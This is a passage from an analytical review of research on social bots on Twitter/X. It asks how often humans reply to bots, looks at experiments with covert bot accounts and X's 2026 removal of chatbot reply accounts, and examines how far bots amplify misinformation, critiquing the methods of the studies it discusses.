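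The suspicion had some basis, since accounts that many people suspected had higher bot scores and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. But an average of only 218 people a day ran such checks, far too few to account for a general reluctance to reply. Many others may have been suspicious without checking, which would have left no record. The comparison also reflects visibility as much as suspicion, since people can only suspect accounts they see.

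Suspicion can increase the number of replies that bots receive as well as reduce it, because some people reply to an account to call it a bot. *You are a Bot!* is about these public accusations on Twitter. Elmas summarises its main finding as people increasingly using them to discredit and dehumanise others in political arguments.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 26% of the accounts were bots. Participants who gave a larger share of their likes and follows to bots were better at detecting them, which contradicts the idea that people who recognise bots avoid them. The paper attributes their better detection to practice, because receiving activity from bots had a weaker and less consistent effect.

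Practice could reasonably explain the result, but the data are correlational, and curious people might both interact with bots more and study them more closely. Likes and follows are also more like retweets than replies, so the result does not show whether people who recognise a bot would still reply to it.

### Which explanations have the most evidence

The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports them as a reason for the difference between retweets and replies.

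| Explanation | Expected effect on retweets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise or suspect bots | Lower, unless people mind talking to a bot more than sharing its posts | Experiments on recognition and on willingness to engage, none on actual replies |
| Bots could not hold a conversation | None | Conjecture by Varol and colleagues and by Luceri and colleagues, with indirect support from the session study |
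| Replying takes effort | None | People retweet far more than they reply, but no test shows that effort matters more with bots |
| Few people see the posts | As low as replies | Measured in the 2026 network and suggested by the likes in the 2022 networks |
| The data credit replies to others | As low as replies | Follows from how Twitter records interactions, and disappears when the comparison uses original posts |

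The explanation that people recognize bots and avoid them is slightly better supported than the others, because it is the only one researchers have tested by asking people how they would treat a bot. However, the experiments did not compare replying with retweeting, and people who are bad at spotting bots can't avoid them consistently. Older bots' limited ability to hold a conversation fits the reply and retweet counts better, since it would reduce replies but not retweets. So far, though, this explanation has only been inferred from the same counts it is supposed to explain.

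The reasons would rank differently if the question were why so many bots get no reaction at all. A small audience would be by far the most important reason, and people recognizing bots would matter little, because they have to see a post before they can suspect its author.

The explanations can also apply at the same time. Someone might see a bot's post only because a friend retweeted it, agree with it, and retweet it without ever considering writing to a stranger. The data would then show a retweet without a reply, even though the person hadn't recognised the bot.

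## When humans do reply to bots

Some studies didn't need a detection program to label bots, because the researchers ran the bots themselves or the platform identified the deceptive accounts. These studies found that people do sometimes reply to bots. But few of them report replies separately from follows, retweets and likes, so they provide more evidence about who responds to bots than about how often people reply.

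*Are You Following a Bot?* (Isaacson, 2011) describes an exchange from February 2011. The account @JamesMTitus, whose profile described a 24-year-old from Christchurch and showed a tabby cat, asked a Twitter user in California named Billy which character from a favourite book he would bring to life. Billy answered "Jesus", the account responded with disbelief and laughter, and the conversation continued. Billy then began following the account. Security specialists in New Zealand had built it for a two-week experiment in social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into doing something.

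The bot's disbelief and laughter would have suited almost any name, so it did not have to understand Billy's answer. Even the software of 2011 could keep a short conversation going if it asked an easy question first. This makes it less likely that poor conversation skills alone explain why older bots got few replies. But a magazine would naturally choose an exchange that worked, and we don't know how many people ignored the same bot.

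### People whom a bot contacted

In *Which Users Reply to and Interact with Twitter Social Bots?*, Wald, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (2013) studied 610 users whom a bot had contacted. Each could reply to the bot, follow it or do neither. Because the bot contacted them directly, a lack of audience is less likely to explain any silence than it is for bots that only post.

The researchers studied two outcomes, replying and interacting, and counted either a reply or a follow as an interaction. For each outcome, they used several algorithms to rank users' traits by how well each trait separated users who responded from those who did not. They then built prediction models from the traits that many of the algorithms selected.

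Users with high Klout scores were more likely both to reply to bots and to interact with them. Klout was a service that rated people's online influence from 1 to 100, using measures such as their number of followers and how often others retweeted them. Apart from Klout score, the most important traits for replying differed from those for interacting, so the people most likely to follow a bot are not necessarily the most likely to reply to it.

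*Predicting Susceptibility to Social Bots on Twitter* (2013), the summary of a DEFCON hacker conference talk about the experiment, lists how many followers a user has and how many accounts they follow as the other strong predictors of interaction. It also reports that more extroverted users were more likely to interact with the bots.

These traits may simply describe sociable people, who answer more messages from strangers of any kind. Wald and colleagues found that their models predicted well only with the best combination of ranking method, learning algorithm and number of traits. With only 610 users and many combinations to try, that combination may have performed best partly by luck.

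### Bots that never addressed anyone

Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*, ran 120 bots for a month to find out which kinds attracted the most attention. Each bot had a name, a short biography and a photograph that volunteers had chosen to look like a typical student's. At random times between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. Pacific time, each bot followed a few users from a list of targets and either retweeted something or published a post. The bots did not reply to or mention anyone.

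The researchers varied four things:

- **Gender:** half of the bots had male names and pictures, and half had female ones.
- **Activity:** half acted about every 30 minutes on average, and half about every hour.
- **Writing:** half copied other people's posts and published them as their own, choosing posts with words that their targets often used. The rest also used a Markov generator, which picks each word according to how often it follows the previous two in a sample of text. One of its posts read "take me to fernandos and you'll see".
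- **Targets:** 40 bots followed randomly chosen users, 40 followed software developers, and 40 followed software developers who were connected to each other. Each group had 200 targets, and the researchers checked by hand that all of them were human.

Twitter suspended 38 of the bots during the month. Most were among the last the researchers created, perhaps because Twitter had noticed many new accounts coming from the same internet addresses. Together, the bots gained 4,601 follows from 1,952 users. They also received 1,991 replies, mentions, retweets and likes from 1,187 users, or about 17 per bot.

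The bots' schedule can be used to estimate how often their posts got a response. A bot that acted every half hour published about 13 posts of its own a day, and one that acted every hour published about 6. If all 120 bots had run for the whole month, they would have published about 35,000 posts, which works out to one interaction for every 17 posts. If the suspended bots published nothing, the rate was one for every 12. These interactions include likes and retweets, so replies must have been rarer, though the paper doesn't report how much rarer.

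It is also unclear how many of the responses came from humans. The bots had 600 targets between them, so at least 1,352 of the 1,952 followers and at least 587 of the 1,187 users who sent the other interactions were not targets. Freitas and colleagues knew which accounts were their bots, but they do not report checking whether these other users were human. Some may have been bots or marketers who followed large numbers of accounts automatically.

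The researchers compared the effects of gender, activity and writing using a factorial design, which tests every combination of several settings. Each setting had two values, which made eight combinations, and each target group had five bots of each kind. The researchers averaged the results for each combination, leaving out suspended bots, and calculated the share of the variation between the averages that each setting explained. The table shows these shares for replies, mentions, retweets and likes.

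| Share of variation explained by | Random users | Developers | Connected developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 41.6% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Writing | 17.3% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Gender | 0.4% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Combinations of these | 40.7% | 52.2% | 39.6% |

Activity mattered most in all three groups, and it explained even more of the variation in followers (49% to 73%). This is plausible because a bot that posts and follows people more often is seen by more users. Connected developers were more likely to follow and interact with bots that had female profiles. They were also the hardest group to win over, and the other developers were the easiest.

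The smaller effects in the table are not reliable. Three settings and their four possible combinations can account for any differences among eight averages, so the percentages always add up to 100, apart from rounding, even when some of the differences are due to chance. If one bot received extra interactions by chance, they would appear as an effect of gender or writing. Combinations account for a large share of the differences, which is hard to explain otherwise and suggests that chance played a considerable part.

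Bots that used the Markov generator gained about as many followers as those that only copied posts. Freitas and colleagues conclude that Twitter users could not tell automatically generated text from human writing. But people may have followed the bots back without reading their posts. Twitter was more likely to suspend the bots that used the generator, so the comparison may have left out the least convincing ones. The generator bots that remained still copied half of their posts.

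### Several bots with the same message

In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) used 39 coordinated bots to spread hashtags on Twitter and test whether people are more likely to adopt a hashtag when they see it from several accounts.

In simple contagion, each exposure has the same chance of persuading someone, whoever it comes from. If that chance is 2%, three exposures give a chance of about 6%, whether one account posts a hashtag three times or three accounts post it once each. In complex contagion, the number of different accounts matters, so three accounts posting once each would be more persuasive than one account posting three times. The complex contagion model described the data better.

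The result suggests that posts from a group of bots can achieve more than the same number of posts from a single bot. However, adopting a hashtag is closer to retweeting than to replying, because it requires no conversation with the account that posted it.

### People who addressed the accounts named to Congress

In November 2017, the US Congress published a list of 2,752 accounts that Twitter had shut down after the 2016 presidential election. In *Behavioral changes associated with interacting with bots on Twitter*, Babutsidze and Vincileoni (2022) call all of these accounts bots and study people who had interacted with the most influential ones.

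Many of the accounts in *Who Falls for Online Political Manipulation?* (Badawy, Lerman and Ferrara, 2018) were troll accounts that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid people to pose as Americans online. The paper describes the accounts behind the Russian campaign as trolls. It is therefore evidence of how people respond to deceptive accounts, but not necessarily of how they respond to software.

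Babutsidze and Vincileoni selected the 50 accounts mentioned by the most verified users. They then looked for people who had included one of these usernames in a post or comment, which covers both mentions and replies. They excluded verified users, anyone who had addressed more than one of the 2,752 accounts, users with an automation score above 10% on Botometer, and anyone whose US state they could not identify. This left 54,106 people.

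About 58% of them, or 31,000 people, had written to or about @ten_gop, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party. Another 7% had written to or about @crystal1johnson, supposedly a Black Lives Matter activist, whose posts Twitter's chief executive had retweeted. Each of 37 other accounts drew less than 1%, so even among the most successful of these accounts, only a few attracted many replies and mentions. People who replied to @ten_gop may have thought they were addressing a political party, which many users would do more readily than answer a stranger.

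About 69% of the users addressed the account only once, though one did so 526 times. That is consistent with most exchanges ending quickly, but the study doesn't report whether the accounts ever answered.

The researchers also collected the 702 million original posts these users had written up to the end of 2020, to see whether their behaviour changed. They compared each user's activity around the first interaction with their activity more than two years earlier. In the table, 1 means no change from the earlier period. The last column adjusts for how much the user posted.

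| Month | Posts written | Likes, retweets and replies received |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| 6 months before | 1.21 | 1.64 |
| First interaction | 3.07 | 3.88 |
| 3 months after | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 6 months after | 1.70 | 4.32 |
| 12 months after | 1.37 | 5.33 |
| 24 months after | 1.10 | 4.05 |

Users wrote about three times as many posts in the month of the first interaction as in the earlier period, and the increase took about 14 months to fade. Their posts also seemed to become twice as long and to name twice as many other users. But the model used monthly totals of words and names, so these two increases may partly reflect the larger number of posts, even though the model adjusted for it.

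The increase in posting began about six months before the first interaction, so the interaction can't have caused all of it. Babutsidze and Vincileoni suggest that people may have seen posts by these accounts, become more active, and addressed the accounts only later. Or people may have become more active for some other reason and then come across the accounts. The researchers rule out the second as the main explanation because it would not produce such a sharp peak in the month of the first interaction.

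That argument is weak, because the more someone posts in a month, the more likely it is that one of those posts will mention a given account. Suppose that a person writes 100 posts a month for eleven months and 400 in the twelfth, and that each post is equally likely to be the one that mentions @ten_gop. The mention then has a 27% chance of falling in the busy month, compared with 8% if every month were equally likely. Across many such people, the month of the mention would average 180 posts, compared with 125 for all months, so there would be a peak of 44% even if @ten_gop had no effect on anyone.

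The size of the increase is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The great majority of first interactions happened from February 2016 to March 2017. If most users tripled their posting in that period and slowed down only gradually, average posting across the sample should have been more than 50% above its usual level by early 2017. But Babutsidze and Vincileoni describe it as stable, with a slight increase around the election.

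They acknowledge that the study had no comparison group and propose collecting data on similar users who never addressed any of the accounts. Without one, the study can show that people often addressed these accounts during unusually active periods, but not that doing so made them more active.

### Bots that use language models

Bots that use language models could help test whether older bots received few replies because they were poor at conversation. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early case, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts called fox8 that appeared to use ChatGPT. The researchers found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted the chatbot's standard refusals, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". This search would have missed bots whose operators filtered out such posts.

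The fox8 accounts replied to and retweeted each other, so the number of replies they received does not measure human interest. The case shows that operators were using language models to run bots by 2023, but not whether people replied to those bots more often than to older ones.

Nobody seems to have published a count from 2025 or 2026 of how often humans on X reply to bots that use language models. Such a count would have to separate first replies from later ones, because a fluent bot might keep people talking for longer without getting more of them to reply in the first place.

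### Chatbot replies on X in 2026

The evidence that bots have been replying to humans is much better. On 23 February 2026, X restricted automated replies to reduce low-quality ones written by language models. According to X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese version of its developer changelog, a program that uses the API may reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. X also limited automated mentions and quotes.

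In *X API blocks automated spam replies*, Cubbins (2026) writes that automated replies, including cryptocurrency spam and replies from fake Elon Musk accounts, had been appearing under popular posts within seconds. The API's block on such replies covers the free plan and the ordinary paid plans, but not large corporate customers or public services. In April, X also stopped developers on the ordinary paid plans from using the API to follow accounts, like posts or quote them, and raised the price of publishing a post with a link to 20 cents.

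Under X's *Automation rules*, which the company updated in the same month, the ban on uninvited automated replies also covers replies to people who merely follow a bot. These rules affect how to interpret any future count. If a bot may reply only to people who have already addressed it, most of its conversations will begin with a human, and it will seem to attract far more human interest than the bots of 2018 did.

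People on X tag Grok, the platform's own chatbot, in posts to ask it questions. They know it is software and want its answer. This suggests that people don't object to talking to bots as such, but it is weak evidence of how they treat a covert bot that addresses them first.

The February restriction did not stop the automated replies. In July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the company had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that chatbots go against X's mission when they engage with users "without a human in the loop".

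According to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, Bier said most of the accounts posted commentary about artificial intelligence. Their operators wanted to build an audience and then get paid by AI companies to promote products. Bier also described one spammer who changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Some operators used Grok to produce replies until X blocked that too.

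The large number of these replies does not show that humans answered them. X did not say how many replies the accounts had sent, how many people had seen them or how many had responded. Operators can profit even if nobody answers, as long as a few readers follow the account. One user quoted by Search Engine Journal assumed instead that people must like such replies.

Even X's own identification of bots is imperfect. Another user told Bier that X had wrongly flagged their account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after they requested a review. A study that relied on the 42,000 removals would therefore probably include some human accounts, though the reports do not indicate how many.

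### The limits of experiments

A controlled experiment with bots that use language models could settle much of this. The older experiments were small or narrow. Wald and colleagues studied 610 people. In the experiment by Freitas and colleagues, two thirds of the bots followed software developers, who may be more curious than other users about automated accounts, or better at recognising them.

Covert experiments also raise an ethical problem, because people can't consent to a study they don't know about. Freitas and colleagues argue that their bots did little harm. The bots posted no spam or malicious links, a few thousand new connections hardly affected a network of Twitter's size, and anyone who disliked a bot's posts could stop following it. The researchers deleted the accounts after a month and promised not to reveal the names of people who had interacted with the bots.

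These precautions limited the harm but did not give people a real choice, because someone who follows what looks like a student's account does not know it is a bot. The paper does not mention telling these people afterwards. The bots also passed off strangers' posts as their own without the writers' consent.

Researchers could not repeat the experiment today without breaking X's rule against bots that pose as people. X would allow an openly labelled bot, but the label might change how people respond.

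Researchers could also recruit volunteers for a simulated social network and tell them about the bots only at the end. This would let them show volunteers the same posts from supposed bots and supposed strangers, and count replies and retweets separately. But volunteers who know they are in a study may reply more than they would on their own phones, where ignoring a stranger is normal.

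## How bots spread misinformation

Four days before the 2016 American presidential election, a website published a fabricated report that Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman practised an occult ritual. More than 30,000 Twitter posts linked to it. Shao and colleagues cite the report as an example of a viral false story, and they think bots help such stories spread in stages. Bots post the link within seconds of its first appearance on Twitter. They repeat it until it looks popular, and some send it to well-known users. People then retweet it, often from a bot. None of these steps requires a person to reply to a bot, so the shortage of human replies does little to stop a false story from spreading.

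There is fairly good evidence that bots do these things, but it is much harder to show that people would have shared the stories less without the bots.

### The first seconds

To find out when bots share stories, Shao and colleagues took 60,000 accounts that had shared the 1,000 most viral stories from low-credibility sources. They compared the bot scores of accounts that shared a story at different times in the first hour after it appeared on Twitter. Likely bots were more common in the first few seconds than later. The researchers conjecture that this early activity exposes many users to a story, making it more likely to go viral.

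The comparison includes only stories that went viral. The average low-credibility source published about 100 articles a week, and most of them went unnoticed. If bots posted the unsuccessful articles just as quickly, early bot activity made little difference to which stories spread. Researchers could check this by comparing bot activity in the first seconds of viral and unsuccessful stories from the same site.

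Some of the early accounts may also have belonged to the websites themselves. An account that automatically posts a site's headlines will be among the first to share a story, but it is only announcing the site's own article.

Shao and colleagues also found that the more often users posted a story, the larger the share of its posts that came from a few accounts, although one would expect each account to matter less as a story reaches more people. Some accounts posted the same article hundreds or even thousands of times. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since no account can post a story hundreds of times if the story has only 30 posts in total. But the pattern also suggests that repetition, and perhaps automation, inflated the totals of the most popular stories.

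These data can't show whether the repetition made anyone more willing to share a story. In the hashtag experiment by Mønsted and colleagues, the number of different accounts mattered, so one account that posts the same thing a thousand times may achieve much less than a thousand accounts that each post it once.

Few of the links to low-credibility articles were in replies. Articles from fact-checking sites also spread mainly through retweets, but replies played a larger part, probably because people answer false claims by linking to corrections. These figures cover only replies that contain a link to the article. People may still have argued with the accounts that posted low-credibility articles, including bots, in replies without links.

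### Who posts the links

Shao and colleagues used Botometer to check a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared at least one link to a low-credibility source. It labelled 6% of them as bots, and these bots had posted 31% of the tweets with such links. On average, each bot had posted about seven times as many of these tweets as each of the other accounts. They also checked 961 of the most active sharers, and Botometer labelled 33% of them as bots.

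The 31% figure is uncertain because it comes from only about 55 accounts (6% of 915), so a handful of extremely active ones could have changed it a great deal. Even by Botometer's count, two thirds of the most active sharers were not bots.

People can post on this scale by hand. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied 664,391 registered American voters who were active on Twitter around the 2020 presidential election. Of these, 2,107 people (0.3%) posted 80% of the group's links to fake news, meaning political stories from sites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial standards. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women.

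Using Botometer and a manual check, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated that at most 7.1% of the supersharers were bots. The supersharers posted at much the same times of day as other users, with similar gaps between posts, and were no more likely to use apps that support automation. But retweets made up 75% of the average supersharer's posts, compared with 33% for the whole group. The researchers think most supersharers retweeted by hand.

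The 7.1% and 33% figures can both be right because the two studies sampled different populations. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues identified voters by matching names and places on Twitter to the electoral roll, a method that leaves out nearly every account with an invented identity. Their study therefore can't be used to estimate how much fake news bots posted in 2020, but it does show that a tiny group of very active accounts can dominate the sharing of fake news without much automation.

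Some of the 33% may also have been people of this kind, whom detectors often mistake for bots. Shao and colleagues considered this problem and report that bot scores did not rise with an account's activity. That is reassuring about Botometer in general, but they did not check the most active sharers individually.

### Human sharing and bot sharing

Humans did most of the retweeting of low-credibility articles. Shao and colleagues found that these humans retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other humans. The result held whether accounts counted as human below a bot score of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The researchers conclude that people, as a group, do not distinguish between low-credibility articles shared by bots and those shared by humans. Later data from the midterms agree, with humans retweeting bots nearly in proportion to how much the bots wrote.

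Shao and colleagues go a step further and argue that bots increased the amount of human sharing. They compared the number of posts by likely bots about each article with the number by likely humans, and human posts grew faster than in proportion. The relationship can be written as

H = c × Bᵃ

where B is the number of bot posts, H is the number of human posts, and c is a constant. If a is 1, twice as many bot posts go with twice as many human posts. If a is above 1, human posts grow faster. With an invented value of 1.3, twice as many bot posts go with about 2.5 times as many human posts, and ten times as many go with about 20 times as many. The researchers take this to mean that each burst of bot activity triggers a disproportionate human response.

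But the same curve could appear if bots had no effect on anyone. Suppose a dull story gets 10 bot posts and 50 human posts, while an exciting one gets twice as many bot posts (20) and four times as many human posts (200). The ten extra bot posts may have persuaded people to write 150 more, or the bots may be programmed to post about whatever is trending and so have picked up the exciting story more often. In the second case, deleting every bot would leave the human totals at 50 and 200.

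The curve also means that bot posts grow more slowly than human posts. A site with a fixed set of bots that post every article a few times would produce that pattern, because the bots would post about as much for a dull story as for an exciting one, while human interest varied widely. So faster-than-proportional growth is no better evidence of cause and effect than proportional growth.

Shao and colleagues did not find the same pattern for fact-checking articles, which supports their conclusion, because a quirk of the method would probably have affected both kinds of article. But people may use bots to promote fact-checks less often or in a different way, and the pattern would then differ even if bots never influenced human sharing. An experiment could settle whether they do by having bots promote a randomly chosen half of a set of harmless stories.

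### Removing accounts from the network

Shao and colleagues also simulated what would happen if Twitter removed certain accounts. They used a network of 227,363 accounts connected by retweets of low-credibility links from May 2016 until the day before the election. They deleted accounts one at a time and counted how many retweets and different articles remained. They tried several orders, starting with the accounts that others retweeted most, those that retweeted others most, or those with the highest bot scores.

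Deleting the most retweeted accounts reduced the spread of links to misinformation the most, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Deleting the accounts with the highest bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles shared. It also reduced the total number of retweets considerably once about 10% of the accounts were gone. The researchers conclude that removing a small percentage of the likeliest bots would virtually eliminate the spread of these links.

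Ten percent of this network is about 22,700 accounts. If Botometer had labelled 6% of the network as bots, as it did in the random sample, about 9,000 of the deleted accounts would have been ones it classified as human.

The simulation also assumes, rather than tests, that people who retweeted a bot would not have found the story elsewhere. Deleting a bot therefore deletes every human retweet of its posts, although many of those people surely would have found a story with 30,000 posts anyway. But the simulation also underestimates bots' influence in one respect, because Twitter's data omit intermediate retweeters, and deleting a bot leaves in place any retweets it prompted by passing on someone else's post. The simulation doesn't account for operators who replace deleted accounts with new ones.

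Bots played a much smaller role in a later test. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) used a 10% sample of public tweets from January to October 2020. They ranked 47,012 accounts by their behaviour in the first two months, then measured how much low-credibility content would have disappeared over the next eight if Twitter had removed the top-ranked accounts. This test is more realistic because a platform must choose which accounts to remove before it knows what they will post.

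Of the four methods tested for choosing which accounts to remove, ranking them by bot score worked worst. Removing more than 2,000 accounts this way left most of the low-credibility content in place. By contrast, removing the ten accounts whose low-credibility posts had earned the most retweets eliminated 34% of all retweets of such content, and removing the top 1,000 eliminated more than 70%.

DeVerna and colleagues then manually reviewed 250 of the leading accounts. More than half were no longer active, mostly because Twitter had suspended them, and some of those may have been bots. About half of the remaining accounts were political, including those of both major American parties and Donald Trump Jr. Others belonged to low-credibility news sites and people who worked for them.

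The two simulations are less contradictory than they seem. DeVerna and colleagues credited an account only with retweets of posts it had written itself, so a bot that only retweeted others received no credit. Shao and colleagues also deleted retweets made by the bots. The later study, by DeVerna and colleagues, suggests that bots seldom originate low-credibility content but may still increase the number of people who see it. If so, removing bots would reduce the amplification but leave most of the material in place.

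### True and false stories

Bots might promote any kind of news, so their presence around false stories does not explain why false stories do well. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) compared true and false stories directly in *The spread of true and false news online*. Although replies may do little to spread false stories, the researchers used them to find the stories. They looked for replies that linked to any of six fact-checking sites, found the posts those replies answered, and collected all the retweets.

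The data cover about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is one original post and its chain of retweets, so ten people who post the same rumour independently start ten cascades. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story, even after the researchers allowed for the author's follower count, activity and verification status.

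To test whether bots caused false stories to spread farther and faster than true ones, Vosoughi and colleagues used an early version of Botometer, removed the accounts it identified as bots, and repeated the analysis. The difference remained. When they added the bots back, true and false stories sped up about equally. The main results also held when they used a different detector, and when they removed every cascade that a bot had started, including the human retweets. They conclude that false news spreads more than true news because people are more likely to share it.

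This is strong evidence about the gap between true and false news, but not about how much false news bots spread. Suppose that without bots a true story reaches 1,000 people and a false one reaches 6,000, and that bots double both figures. The false story still reaches six times as many people as the true one, so bots don't explain its advantage, even though they added 6,000 people to its audience.

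Shao and colleagues make two objections. One is that Vosoughi and colleagues studied only stories that fact-checkers had examined, which are a small part of what low-credibility sites publish. Vosoughi and colleagues had anticipated this and asked three students to judge another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The difference between true and false stories was almost the same in these cascades.

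The other, more serious objection is that a bot can retweet a link first posted by a human and bring it to people who then retweet it themselves. Removing the bot from the data removes its retweet but not the human retweets that followed. The comparison may therefore miss some of the bots' influence, but this would affect the conclusion only if bots boosted false stories more than true ones in this way.

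Vosoughi and colleagues think people share false stories partly because they are novel. False stories differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and people's replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Both findings can be explained without bots.

### What people could have seen

Shao, DeVerna, Vosoughi and their colleagues all started with posts about certain stories or from certain websites, and looked at who shared them. Adam Dunn and colleagues instead picked 53,188 active American Twitter users at random and checked which of 21 million vaccine-related posts from 2017 to 2019 each user could have seen, based on the accounts they followed. The typical user could have seen 757 posts about vaccines in those three years, according to the University of Sydney's *Influence of bots on spreading vaccine information not as big as you think* (2020).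 Of these, 27 were critical of vaccination, and none came from bots.

These figures are medians, so half of the users could have seen more. A quarter could have seen at least 12 vaccine posts from bots, or only about four a year, including posts that were not critical of vaccines. About 37% of the users retweeted something about vaccines, 4.5% retweeted something critical of them, and 2.1% retweeted a bot.

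Users were more likely to retweet bots if most of the vaccine posts they could have seen were critical. Of this group, which made up 5.8% of users, 35% retweeted critical posts and 8.8% retweeted vaccine posts by bots. The critical posts they shared came mainly from other people in their communities. Dunn (2020), in *Do Twitter bots spread vaccine misinformation?*, therefore argues that researchers should pay more attention to these communities and less to bots.

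Bots can post a third of the links to dubious stories while the typical user sees nothing the bots post, because exposure depends on how many people each post reaches as well as on the number of posts.

Suppose bots write 31 of every 100 posts that link to false stories, each bot post reaches 20 people, and each human post reaches 200. The bot posts then get 620 views and the human posts get 13,800, so bots account for about 4% of the views. If most of those 620 views come from a few people who follow many bots, the typical user sees none of the bot posts.

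The result depends entirely on the reach figures, which are invented. If posts by bots reached as many people as posts by humans, bots would account for 31% of the views. The bots in the midterm data were probably closer to this equal reach, since humans retweeted them nearly as readily as they retweeted other humans. The accounts in the 2026 data-centre network that got no engagement were at the other extreme.

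The studies also covered different populations. Shao and colleagues studied accounts that had shared at least one low-credibility link, and the midterm researchers studied people who posted about the election. Dunn and colleagues included people who had little interest in vaccines. Bots can be prominent among people who argue about a subject even if everyone else rarely sees them.

Very active humans can reach a considerable audience. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 5.2% of the registered voters they studied followed at least one supersharer. Supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower from the accounts that person followed. The median supersharer had 1,148 followers, compared with 163 for the median voter in the study.

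Both studies estimated what people saw based on the accounts they followed, rather than measuring it directly. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues note in their *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* that this leaves out posts that Twitter recommends from other accounts. In 2023, Twitter said that such posts made up about half of its main feed.

If bots work largely by influencing what Twitter recommends, as Tsvetkova and colleagues argue, Dunn's method could miss much of their influence. For example, if a hundred bots retweet a politician's false claim and Twitter then shows it to a million people, the method would not count the bots' contribution, because those people saw a post by a politician. No outside researcher could have measured that contribution without Twitter's help. But nobody has shown that this happened on a large scale, so the gap in the evidence is not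 a reason to assume that the bots' hidden influence was large.

### QAnon posts in the midterm year

In the year-long midterm data, Luceri and colleagues found 1.6 million posts about QAnon, a conspiracy theory that arose among supporters of Donald Trump. Very active bots wrote or retweeted 62% of them. An account counted as very active if its first and last posts in the data were more than a day apart and it averaged more than one post a day between them. An account that posted three times in two days and then stopped could qualify, but most of these bots were much busier. The roughly 32,000 very active bots averaged about 1,170 posts each across the whole dataset.

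The same bots made up 3.4% of the accounts in the midterm discussion but produced 38% of all posts. They would therefore have dominated almost any topic, but their share of QAnon posts was even higher, at about 1.6 times their share of the whole discussion. Very active humans produced another 28% of the QAnon posts, slightly less than their 34% share of the whole discussion.

Luceri and colleagues identified the posts with a list of 21 hashtags. Some, such as #qanon, clearly refer to the theory, although people also use them to mock or criticise it. Others are much broader, such as #wakeupamerica, which Baribi-Bartov and colleagues list among slogans for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump in 2020. Searching by hashtag may also have raised the bots' share, as it probably did in Ng and Carley's data.

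The 62% is a share of posts, and Luceri and colleagues do not report how many people saw the QAnon posts or how many humans retweeted them. They found that a third of human retweets in the midterm discussion as a whole were of bots' posts, but people may have treated QAnon posts differently. Botometer may also have misclassified some devoted believers who posted all day as bots.

### Covid-19

Early in the pandemic, a widely reported estimate attributed 45% of posts about Covid-19 to bots. Himelein-Wachowiak, Giorgi and colleagues (2021) report in *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media* that Twitter disputed the estimate, blaming detectors that mistake people for bots. They avoided that problem by starting with accounts that earlier researchers had already identified as bots. They found 3,953 that were still posting in 2020, and in each of five collections, between 53% and 66% had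 mentioned Covid-19 at least once. But almost everybody mentioned Covid-19 in 2020, and Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues did not check whether the bots' posts were true.

Xu and Sasahara (2021), in *Characterizing the roles of bots on Twitter during the COVID-19 infodemic*, separated reliable from unreliable material. They collected English posts about the virus from 20 February to 31 May 2020 and selected those on four topics: the World Health Organization, Donald Trump, and conspiracy theories about 5G phone networks and Bill Gates. They called an account non-credible on a topic if it shared links from a list of 893 unreliable websites and none from a list of 32 reliable ones, and credible if it shared links only from the reliable list and none from the unreliable one. They counted accounts that Botometer scored at 0.54 or higher as bots.

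Most of the bots that could be classified shared reliable sources. In the discussion of Trump, credible bots made up 23.5% of the labelled users and non-credible bots 3.2%. The figures were 18.0% and 6.0% for Bill Gates, and 8.8% and 1.6% for 5G. There were about three to seven times as many credible bots as non-credible ones, even on the two topics that Xu and Sasahara chose because conspiracy theories had spread about them. Some of the accounts classified as credible bots were probably people who shared a lot of news.

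On average, bots got retweets from fewer users than humans did on all four topics. But non-credible bots did better than credible ones, and a few were as popular as successful human accounts. Non-credible bots also tended to retweet prominent right-wing accounts, such as the Daily Caller website and Donald Trump Jr. Xu and Sasahara call this behaviour parasitic, because these bots relied on material from accounts that were already influential. DeVerna and colleagues later found that bots seldom originate low-credibility content, which is consistent with this behaviour.

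Xu and Sasahara then compared how much each group retweeted from day to day. On the subject of Bill Gates, the activity of non-credible bots rose and fell with that of non-credible humans (a correlation of 0.91) but not with that of credible humans (0.04). They suggest that the bots followed the non-credible humans and amplified what those humans shared. Daily totals can't show which group acted first, though, and both may have reacted to the same news.

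The study's check of its bot labels is also weaker than it sounds. Two people independently classified 200 accounts as human or automated. They agreed with each other well above chance (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that doesn't show that they agreed with Botometer.

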